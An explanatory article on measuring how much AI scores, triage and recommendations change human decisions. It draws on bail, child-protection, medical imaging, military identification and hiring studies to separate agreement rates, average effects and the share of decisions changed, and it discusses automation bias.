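# Measuring how much an AI step shaped a final human decision

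## What it means for an AI step to influence a human decision

Courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies now make many decisions in two stages, with software processing the material before a person decides. A judge setting bail may find a risk score in the file. A hiring manager may meet only the applicants near the top of a sorted list. An *upstream AI step* is any part of such a process in which software scores, sorts, ranks or summarises material before a person decides. The *final decision* is the choice made by the person with authority over the outcome.

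A person's signature on a final decision reveals little about how much the software influenced it. A judge may glance at the software's score and ignore it, or may set bail because of it, and the court record will look the same either way. Distinguishing these cases is a problem of cause and effect, which researchers in statistics, economics and human-computer interaction approach by comparing the decision a person made with the one that person would have made if the AI step had been absent or different.

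### Forms of the upstream step

The most studied form is a score or recommendation about a single case, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the PSA as rating a defendant from 1 to 6 on each of two risks, missing a court date and being arrested again, and adding a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation on release. The judge still has the whole case file and can weigh the score against the rest of it.

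Triage, ranking and summaries can influence a decision without containing a recommendation, so the person may have nothing to agree or disagree with. Triage software sorts cases into tracks, so that some go to a specialist, some wait, and some may close without anyone reading them. Ranking software puts cases in order, and people work down from the top, often stopping before the end. Both can affect cases that the decision-maker never opens. A summary condenses a long file into a short text that the person uses to decide, so it can affect the decision by leaving out a fact.

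Real systems mix these forms, and they also combine software with office rules. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child-protection hotline uses a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20 and labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory screen-in". A call worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave such a case uninvestigated, so any effect of the label comes partly from the approval rule.

### Potential decisions

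Suppose a supervisor has one case and two possible actions. The supervisor's *potential decisions* are the decision they would make on that case with the AI output, and the decision they would make on it without. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write these as D(1) and D(0). With two actions there are four possible pairs, and so four types of case. If the action is to investigate a family, the types are these:

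| Decision with the AI output | Decision without it | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Investigated either way |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | Investigated only with the output |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Investigated only without the output |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | Investigated neither way |

The AI step changed the decision in the two middle rows but not in the other two. Studies of responses to a stimulus use the same scheme. *Pseudo-strata learning via maximizing misclassification reward* (2025), a paper on online advertising, sorts customers by whether an advertisement persuades them, discourages them or has no effect on them.

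Nobody can see which type a given case belongs to, because once the supervisor has read the AI output, the decision they would have made without it never happens. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Kallus, 2022, *What's the Harm?*). Giving the file to a second supervisor does not solve it, because a different person may decide differently anyway, and the first supervisor may remember the file if it comes back a month later.

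Laboratory researchers often try to get around the problem by having participants give an answer, see the AI advice, and then revise their answer if they wish. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this procedure in 20 of them. It comes close to solving the problem, but participants have already committed to an answer when they see the advice, and they might have decided differently if they had seen it from the start.

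### One hundred flagged referrals

Suppose software flags 100 child-protection referrals (reports that a child may be at risk) for investigation, and supervisors decide which families get a visit. Suppose also that someone could see both potential decisions on every referral, and counted them as follows:

| | Would investigate without the flag | Would not investigate without the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
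| Investigates with the flag | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Does not investigate with the flag | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI output. The software flagged all 100 referrals, so a supervisor agrees with it whenever they investigate. Supervisors investigate 50 + 15 = 65 cases, so the agreement rate is 65%.

The *average effect* is the difference in how often supervisors investigate with and without the AI step. They investigate 65 families with the flag and would have investigated 55 without it, so the average effect is 10 percentage points.

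The *share of decisions changed* is the fraction of cases whose two potential decisions differ, in either direction. Here they differ in 15 + 5 = 20 cases, so the share is 20%.

The agreement rate measures how often staff and software reach the same decision, but it is a poor guide to influence. Supervisors would have made 50 of the 65 matching decisions anyway, and if the county had recorded the flags and hidden them, supervisors would still have matched the software in 55 cases. The average effect is useful for planning next year's budget for home visits, because the county will have to pay for ten more visits per hundred referrals. The share changed measures how many families received a different decision because of the software. The average effect is only half as large in this example, because the five investigations that the flag prevented cancel out five of those it produced.

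A flag for investigation can stop an investigation in several ordinary ways. It might prompt a supervisor to check the family's records and find that a colleague visited three weeks ago. Or the supervisor might distrust the software and be less inclined to investigate when it flags a family. Staff might also be scarce, so that investigators sent to one flagged family are not free for the next. In that situation, the decision on one referral depends on the flags on all the others, so "with" has to mean flags on every referral and "without" has to mean flags on none.

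The literature uses similar names for other fractions from the same table. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they end up with the AI's choice, given that their own choice was different. Supervisors on their own would have left 45 families alone, and the flag changed their decision in 15 of those cases, so their reliance level is one third. This calculation excludes the five prevented investigations because the supervisors' own choice in those cases matched the flag, and the paper leaves reliance undefined when the two match. Another fraction, 15 out of 65, is the probability of necessity, which matters when an investigated family asks whether the flag caused its investigation.

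### What a trial can and cannot recover

In practice nobody has the full table. The best a county can usually do is run a randomised trial in which supervisors see the flag on only a random half of such referrals. With enough referrals, the trial would give the two totals, 65% and 55%, but not the four numbers inside the table. Random assignment makes the two halves alike in everything but the flag, so the 10-point difference is a sound estimate of the flag's average effect.

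Let *b* be the percentage of families whom supervisors would investigate only without the flag. The average effect is 10 points, so the percentage investigated only with the flag must be *b* + 10, and the share of decisions changed is 2*b* + 10. The families counted in *b* are all among the 55% whom supervisors investigate without the flag and the 35% whom they do not investigate with it, so *b* can be anywhere from 0 to 35. The share of decisions changed is therefore between 10% and 80%.

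| | Either way | Only with the flag | Only without it | Neither way | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 55 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 10% |
| The example | 50 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 20% |
| Most changes | 20 | 45 | 35 | 0 | 80% |

A trial would give the same 65% and 55% in all three rows. In general, if supervisors investigate a fraction p₁ of cases with the flag and p₀ without it, *b* (as a fraction) is at least the larger of 0 and p₀ − p₁, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Kallus proved that limits of this kind are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data equally well, even with an infinite sample. If half of all cases end in an investigation under both conditions, the trial would find no average effect, but the AI step may have changed no decisions or every one of them.

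Splitting the cases into groups narrows the range. Suppose half of the 100 families have a previous record with the agency. Among those 50, supervisors investigate 45 with the flag and 30 without it. Among the other 50, they investigate 20 with the flag and 25 without it, so the flag must have prevented at least five investigations in that group. Adding the limits for the two groups shows that the flag changed between 20% and 70% of all decisions. The lower limit has doubled, but the upper one is still too high to be much use. Kallus found that the answer becomes exact only in the special case where, within each group, all the decisions with the flag are the same or all the decisions without it are the same. If supervisors never investigate a certain kind of report unless it carries a flag, then every investigation of such a report is a changed decision.

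Another way to narrow the range is to add an assumption, such as that a flag never leads a supervisor to skip an investigation they would otherwise have opened. Then *b* is zero, and the share of decisions changed equals the average effect. Anyone who reads an average effect as the share of decisions the software changed is making this assumption, even if they don't state it. In the example, it would give 10%, half the true figure.

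### The same gap in real decisions

Two trials of the PSA show how much agreement with a tool can differ from its influence. In both, researchers computed the recommendation for every case but showed it to judges in only a random subset, so the trials also measure how often judges agreed with recommendations they had not seen. Ben-Michael and colleagues report on Dane County, Wisconsin, and Imai and colleagues on four counties in Utah, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts and shares, and "release" means that the judge did not require cash bail.

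| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches the PSA recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge orders release | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Showing judges the tool's recommendation raised their agreement with it by about six points in both Wisconsin and Utah. Agreement was much higher in Wisconsin, but most of it was there before judges saw the recommendation, so agreement alone would wrongly suggest that the tool had far more influence there.

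The average effects differ too, and the one from Dane County is misleading on its own. The release rate there hardly changed because two opposite effects nearly cancelled. Showing the judge the PSA raised the use of cash bail from 43% to 52% of cases when the PSA recommended cash bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% when the PSA recommended release. Kallus's limits, applied separately to the two kinds of recommendation, put the share of decisions changed in Dane County between about 5% and 51%, before accounting for sampling error. This range is probably typical of how precisely one well-run trial can estimate the number of changed decisions.

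*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions at Allegheny County's child protection hotline before and after it adopted a risk-scoring tool. Staff investigated about 45% of referrals in both periods, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has resources for. But the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose risk was high enough for the mandatory label, and fell among those with low and moderate scores. Because this was not a trial, something else could have changed at the same time, although the researchers found no sign of a shift in policy or in the types of calls.

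Influence can occur even without a rise in agreement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers could consult a risk score before choosing which families to investigate. Access to the score raised neither the total number of investigations nor the number among high-scoring children. An analyst looking only at those numbers would have concluded that the workers ignored the score.

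Hospital records suggest that the score helped workers judge which children could safely go without an investigation. Random assignment meant that children in the two groups faced the same risk at the outset. Among the children whom workers decided not to investigate, those in the group with the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined index (standard error 0.033). Investigations could not have protected these children, so better choices by the workers are the likeliest explanation. The estimate is imprecise, but other evidence agrees with it. In the group with the score, investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited, and the teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. The score seems to have changed what workers paid attention to without moving their decisions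 closer to the score itself.

### Compared with what?

Every figure so far depends on what "without the AI step" means. Suppose that before the county bought its software, two supervisors read every file together and investigated 70 of these 100 families. The flag lowers investigations by 5 points compared with that older process. Now suppose the software showed "low risk" instead of a flag, and supervisors investigated 40 families. The flag raises investigations by 25 points compared with that. The effect is still 10 points compared with the present process with the flag hidden. All three figures are correct, and each describes a different change the county could make.

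Imai and colleagues distinguish two of these comparisons in their Utah trial, using separate symbols for whether the judge received a recommendation and for what it recommended. The trial randomised only whether the judge received one. Its results can therefore show what would happen if a court stopped supplying the PSA, but estimating what would happen if the PSA recommended release more often requires further assumptions.

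For some time, a software fault caused the Allegheny tool to display wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later computed the correct ones and found that staff investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was far too low. The tool's arrival coincided with a 13-point rise in the investigation rate for this group, yet replacing a correct score with a wrong one seemed to make no difference. The fault did not occur at random, and the affected cases may have differed in other ways. Workers could also still see the underlying records and hear the allegation. Even so, the two comparisons give opposite answers about whether the tool mattered.

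Using an AI tool can also change the person making the decision. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that someone who has just lost a familiar tool may decide differently from someone who never had it, so a decision "without the tool" can refer to either case.

### Ignoring, complying and defying

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, build the choice of comparison into the potential decisions themselves. They consider a manager hiring staff with the help of an algorithm that can recommend hiring, recommend not hiring, or stay silent on a particular applicant. The manager then has three potential decisions on each applicant, which makes eight combinations. McLaughlin and Spiess sort these into four types of response:

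| Response | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Makes the same decision whatever the algorithm recommends |
| Comply | Hires on a "hire" recommendation and rejects on a "don't hire" |
| Defy | Does the opposite of either recommendation |
| Change | Makes one decision when there is no recommendation, and the other when there is a recommendation of either sort |

These differ from the four types of case in the child-protection example, which rest on two potential decisions. A manager who complies with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

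For most of their analysis, McLaughlin and Spiess rule out defying and changing. They assume that a recommendation can only move a person towards the recommended action, which statisticians call monotonicity. This greatly simplifies the analysis, because the manager's decision then depends only on whether they comply and what they would choose without a recommendation. They argue that defiance makes sense mainly when an algorithm is badly designed or the manager's incentives are perverse. That seems reasonable for a simple hiring recommendation, but it is harder to accept for a risk score, which may lead a supervisor to check the file and find a reason not to act.

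They also distinguish between an algorithm that gives no output on a case and having no algorithm at all. If an algorithm usually comments on applicants but gives no comment on one, the manager may infer something from that, perhaps that the case is close, and look harder. The decision can then differ from the one the same manager would make if the company had no algorithm. A trial that hides the output on some cases but not others may have this problem, unless staff know that the gaps are random.

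Their online experiment compared the effects of two algorithms on the same task. Participants made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, and whether someone was a good hire depended on both. One group had no algorithm. A second group had a "predictive" algorithm that recommended whatever was most often right given the personality type. A third group had a "complementary" algorithm designed around what participants did not know. It disregarded engineering applicants, because participants already knew they were all good, and its advice was tailored to the other two jobs.

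| | Followed the recommendation | Hired | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 80.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 74.4% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

The complementary algorithm must have changed at least 12% of decisions, because the share that were correct rose by 12 percentage points and a decision cannot go from wrong to right without changing. Yet participants followed it less often than the predictive algorithm, and its average effect on hiring was practically zero, so both of these measures make it look like the weaker influence. The researchers could work out the 12% only because they had invented the applicants and knew the right answer for each.

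### Influence, accuracy and blame

A gain in accuracy shows that an AI step changed decisions, but a step can also change decisions without improving accuracy, because the changes may make decisions worse or cancel each other out. In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA moved bail decisions towards its recommendations, yet Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well those decisions separated defendants who would go on to miss court or be arrested again from those who would not.

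Much of the experimental literature does not separate agreeing with an AI from being influenced by it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten classify a participant's behaviour only by whether the advice and the final answer were right, without using the participant's own first answer. A person who accepts wrong advice counts as over-relying on the AI, but if they would have made the same mistake alone, the advice may have had no effect. Eight of the studies report plain agreement rates, which have the same weakness. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice.

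Guo and colleagues separate these questions by splitting the loss from imperfect use of advice into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and one from following it in the wrong cases. Supervisors who changed their decisions because of the flag in 15 of 45 cases might have followed it at the right overall rate but for the wrong 15 families. Finding out requires knowing what happened to the children, which the potential decisions do not include.

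Assigning blame takes a further step, because it requires a standard for what people ought to have done. Suppose a supervisor visits a family only because of the flag and finds a child in danger. The software's influence is complete, but nobody is at fault. Suppose another supervisor dismisses a well-founded flag, as they would have dismissed the file without it, and the child comes to harm. The software had no influence on that decision, but there may be serious fault. Among the supervisors who would have visited the 50 families anyway, some may have read the whole file and others only the flag. Because the software changed none of those 50 decisions, a measure of influence can't show which supervisors were careful.

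## Laboratory experiments on scores and recommendations

Researchers in a laboratory can control the content of the AI output, which nobody could do in a working court. A county can hide a risk score from some of its supervisors, but it can't deliberately show them a false one. With invented or long-closed cases, researchers can randomise both whether a person sees advice and whether the advice is correct, then record what the person decides.

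Researchers can randomise whether advice appears, to measure the average effect of having it, or whether the advice is correct, to measure how much the decision depends on what it says. Suppose 100 doctors look at the same scan, and half see software advice that it is benign while the other half see advice that it is malignant. If 70% of the first group call the scan benign, against 40% of the second, then the content of the advice determined the answer for at least about 30% of the doctors. To find out what they would have said without advice, the researchers would need a third group that sees none.

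Giving participants wrong advice avoids the weakness of the agreement rate, because competent people seldom reach the same wrong answer on their own. If many people give that answer when they use the software and few do when they work without it, the software is the likely cause. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, despite other available evidence.

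### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of watching an aircraft's instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's longer report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

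The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no alert, so students could make an *error of omission*, which means failing to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. On the other six, it gave a wrong instruction, so they could make an *error of commission*, which means following an automated instruction without checking it or despite other evidence.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Both groups faced identical events, so the 38-percentage-point difference is a fair estimate of the aid's effect on their attention. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Blind faith doesn't explain this very well, since they underestimated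 the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

Skitka found that students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7, because the aid helped on the many events it handled properly. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the full set. The aid strongly influenced responses in both directions, and an experimenter who scored only its failures would have missed the larger part of its influence.

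In a second experiment, Skitka tested several safeguards on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither kind of error changed significantly when a second person watched the instruments, when students were told that they must verify every instruction, or when the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

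Omission errors matter for tracing influence because, when an aid gives no alert, the file contains nothing for a person to agree or disagree with. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes a more recent experiment in breast screening. The median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71%, but fell to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so part of the AI's influence came before they consciously weighed its advice.

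### Answering first, or seeing the advice at once

Most experiments on reliance ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise their answer, which lets researchers see individual changes of mind. Researchers can instead show the advice together with the case, as most workplace software does, and compare groups who saw different advice or none. This is closer to ordinary use but gives only group averages.

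For a choice between two options, the usual measure of these changes is the *switch rate*:

switch rate = (cases in which the person switches to the advised answer) ÷ (cases in which the first answer differed from the advice)

Suppose a person judges 100 cases and their first answer matches the advice in 70 of them. They switch to the advice in six of the other 30. The switch rate is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%, while the final agreement rate is 76% and the share of all decisions that changed is 6%. Some published figures divide by all cases and others by only some of them, so reported rates can differ greatly between two experiments in which people behaved the same way.

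For numerical judgments, researchers use the *weight of advice*. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then:

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 28%. The weight of advice is (28 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.4. Another pathologist starts at 10%, sees the same advice and settles on 22%, which also gives a weight of 0.4. If a laboratory test requires at least 25% tumour cells, the advice has changed the first pathologist's decision about the test but not the second's. The weight of advice therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions that changed.

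The formula also works poorly when the first estimate is close to the advice. A pathologist who starts at 38%, sees 40% and ends at 36% has a weight of −1, and one who starts at exactly 40% has no defined weight. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common fix, which divides the distance moved, |F − I|, by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice, |F − A|. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the change. For the first pathologist it gives 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.33, which suggests moderate reliance on the advice even though the pathologist moved away from it.

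Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may change how much the advice influences them. They may want to stand by an answer they have just given. They have also had to examine the case, perhaps more carefully than someone who sees the advice straight away, which leaves little room for errors of omission. But they may take a second request for an answer as a hint that the first was wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, note that several studies recommend recording a first decision as a safeguard for clinicians. If this works, experiments that use it will underestimate influence in workplaces that don't. None of the experiments described here directly compared asking first with showing the advice straight away, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

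### Doctors given wrong readings

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade from the start. The researchers had chosen these suggestions but presented them as an AI system's. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

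When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced. These differences are large, but some of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy, because the comparison doesn't include the radiologists' accuracy without a suggestion.

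Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used a stricter version of this comparison with 20 radiology residents. The researchers used a language model to help write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, and made two versions of each, one with a sensible estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate. For each case, half of the residents saw only the sensible version and the other half saw only the misleading one, so case difficulty was the same on both sides of the comparison.

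| | Right next step chosen, sensible estimate | Right next step chosen, misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Among residents early in training, the estimate determined whether the decision was right in roughly a third of cases or more. Their accuracy on cancers fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents were hardly affected on average, but with only ten people in each group and text in place of images, this is weak evidence that experienced radiologists are unaffected. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a clear effect on experienced radiologists.

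Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also found that a misleading estimate could influence residents' choice of next step without influencing their diagnosis. Residents chose the next step that the misleading estimate pointed to in 19.4% of the misleading cases they had graded correctly on BI-RADS. A study that recorded only the diagnosis would have missed this.

The study counts any answer that matches the misleading advice as automation bias, which is a looser definition than its design allows. Residents early in training chose the wrong next step in 22.7% of cases even when given a sensible estimate, so the misleading advice probably did not cause some of the errors they made after seeing it.

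### Experts who answered alone first

Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower figure, about 7%, among 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from an AI model. The researchers used a real model, with its own mistakes, to see how people respond to realistic errors. They scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a type of DNA test.

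Of the 560 judgments made with the AI, 67 (12%) started on the opposite side of the 25% line from the AI and ended on the AI's side. The experts corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38. The 7% figure is 38 out of 560, so its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled the expert.

Even the 12% may overstate the AI's influence. Pathologists are known to differ in their estimates of tumour cells, and an expert who looks at an image again after two weeks may well give an estimate on the other side of the line without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

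Whether the AI helped also depends on the scoring rule. Under the 25% rule, the AI's influence caused more errors than it corrected. But the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. The AI could therefore look harmful to a laboratory that only needs to determine eligibility for the DNA test and helpful to one that reports the percentage.

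Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight the experts gave the AI by fitting a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The first estimate received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. This is some evidence that the AI influenced the experts, but its weight is probably inflated. The AI and the expert looked at the same image, so the AI's estimate could help predict what the expert would conclude after a second look, even if the expert never saw that estimate. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were inaccurate, though less strongly, so the shared image is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

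Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The number of overturned correct judgments was 19 both with and without it, but time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The overturned judgments were also further from the truth under time pressure, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. Counting only the switches would have missed both effects.

Other experiments that collected a first judgment found effects of similar size. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that wrong advice overturned correct medical judgments in 6% to 11% of cases. In a study that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. The AI changed their BI-RADS grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, so it quite often affected a reader's confidence without changing the grade.

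### Cadets and aircraft

Automation bias in military target identification could lead to deaths. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. Some rounds included no advice. The researchers randomised the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether participants were told that its source had been thoroughly tested.

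In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The denominators again include trials with correct advice. In a model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Military education may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. Taking advice is quite reasonable for someone who is guessing. The difference between the groups did persist after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

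Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as evidence of *algorithm aversion*, an unjustified reluctance to use automated advice. That figure looks too high. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of these trials and to count cadets who were already right, and had no reason to switch, as having rejected the advice.

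The human-analyst condition is useful, and most of these experiments lack one. Cadets were about as likely to switch for a human as for an AI, but nearly twice as likely to switch when they heard that the source had been thoroughly tested. At least for these cadets, much of the apparent response to automation may be a response to advice from any source that seems reliable.

### Hiring decisions without a right answer

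Effects were much larger when the evidence did not point to either answer. In a 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose which applicants to interview for 16 occupations, across 1,526 hiring scenarios. The researchers matched the résumés of White and non-White candidates for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and community groups. Participants made some choices without AI, some with neutral recommendations, and some with recommendations that moderately or severely favoured one racial group.

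Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The 90% figure comes from the severe condition, in which the AI recommended candidates from only one group, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the human-resources magazine HCAMag. This is strong evidence that the AI influenced decisions, because participants' choices were close to even without it.

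Following the AI here was less clearly automation bias in the strict sense, because the candidates were about equally good. A participant who followed the recommendation on any one vacancy was not ignoring evidence that someone else was better. The harm appears only across many vacancies, when the same group keeps losing. Real applicants usually differ more than these did, which would give a hiring manager more reason to overrule the software. But close calls between similar candidates are common in hiring, and a biased recommendation could influence those decisions most. Wilson and colleagues also found that participants with a low opinion of the recommendations could still be swayed by them in some circumstances.

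Pooling all the jobs could have hidden this influence because opposite effects can cancel out, as they nearly did in the Dane County bail trial. In one of the severe conditions, the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status jobs. Across all the jobs, about half of the chosen candidates might therefore have been White, the same as without AI.

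### Physicians with access to a chatbot

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial from 2024 that seemed to point the other way. Physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, then a leading language model. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model working alone scored 92%. If the physicians with access had simply adopted its answers, they should have outscored the others by about 18 points rather than two.

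This trial tested access to a tool, whereas the other experiments showed people a specific recommendation. A physician with access still had to decide what to ask, read the reply and recognise when it was better than their own idea. Improvements and new errors could also have cancelled out, leaving only a small difference in scores. Still, the trial shows that a highly accurate model may do little to help the people who use it.

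In a later trial, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians who had received training in AI. Sánchez treats this as a preliminary signal, but it fits the other evidence here. Physicians may fail to benefit from good advice in one setting and follow bad advice in another, so the 2024 result doesn't show that language models have little influence on doctors. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and we can infer little from the result about how physicians would respond to its successors.

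### Why the figures differ

The headline figures range from 3.9% to 90%, but they measure different things.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | When people answered | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 suggestions | With the advice in view | 19.8% to 45.5% of mammograms graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of the estimates | With the advice in view | Correct decisions fell from 84.0% to 67.3% |
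| Rosbach and colleagues | A real model's own errors | Alone, then with advice two weeks later | 7% of all judgments changed from right to wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | Correctness set at random | Before the advice, then again after it | 3.9% (cadets) and 9.0% (public) of trials ended in a switch to wrong advice |
| Wilson and colleagues | Biased, but with no clearly better candidate | With the advice in view | Favoured group preferred up to 90% of the time |

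The lowest figures come from experiments that recorded a first answer and used all trials as the denominator. Some of the remaining variation probably reflects real differences in behaviour. People resist wrong advice better when they can check it, as the cadets could, and when they are good at the task. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI somewhat less. In the flight simulator, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

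None of these answers affected a patient or applicant, so the effect of stakes is harder to assess. Real consequences might make people more careful, or more anxious to have the software's backing. In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias, but these experiments did not test that.

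How often advice is wrong also affects people's behaviour, because someone who keeps catching errors will learn to check. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how readily people would follow a rare error from a system they had trusted for years.

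Planted errors also tend to differ from natural ones. In the breast-imaging simulation, the misleading risk estimates differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents' median confidence in them was 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sensible estimates. Real systems are likely to make many of their errors on ambiguous cases, where people are also unsure and less able to object.

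Even a perfectly realistic planted error would measure only part of the AI's influence in ordinary use. Suppose an AI system misreads 20 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists working alone would misread a tenth of the scans, whether or not the AI was right about them. Suppose also that seeing the AI's reading corrects half of their mistakes when it is right, overturns a third of their correct readings when it is wrong, and changes nothing else.

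| | AI right (980 scans) | AI wrong (20 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone would be wrong | 98 | 2 |
| Radiologist alone would be right | 882 | 18 |
| Readings that the AI changes | 49 | 6 |

An experimenter who planted errors would report that wrong advice overturned a third of correct readings. In ordinary use, the AI changed 55 of the 1,000 readings, or 5.5%, and 49 of those changes were improvements. If the same system were wrong on 200 scans, it would change 40 readings for the better and 60 for the worse, even though the radiologists responded to right and wrong advice as before. Estimating a system's influence in use from a laboratory rate also requires knowing how often the system is wrong, how often its users would be wrong without it, and how they respond when it is right.

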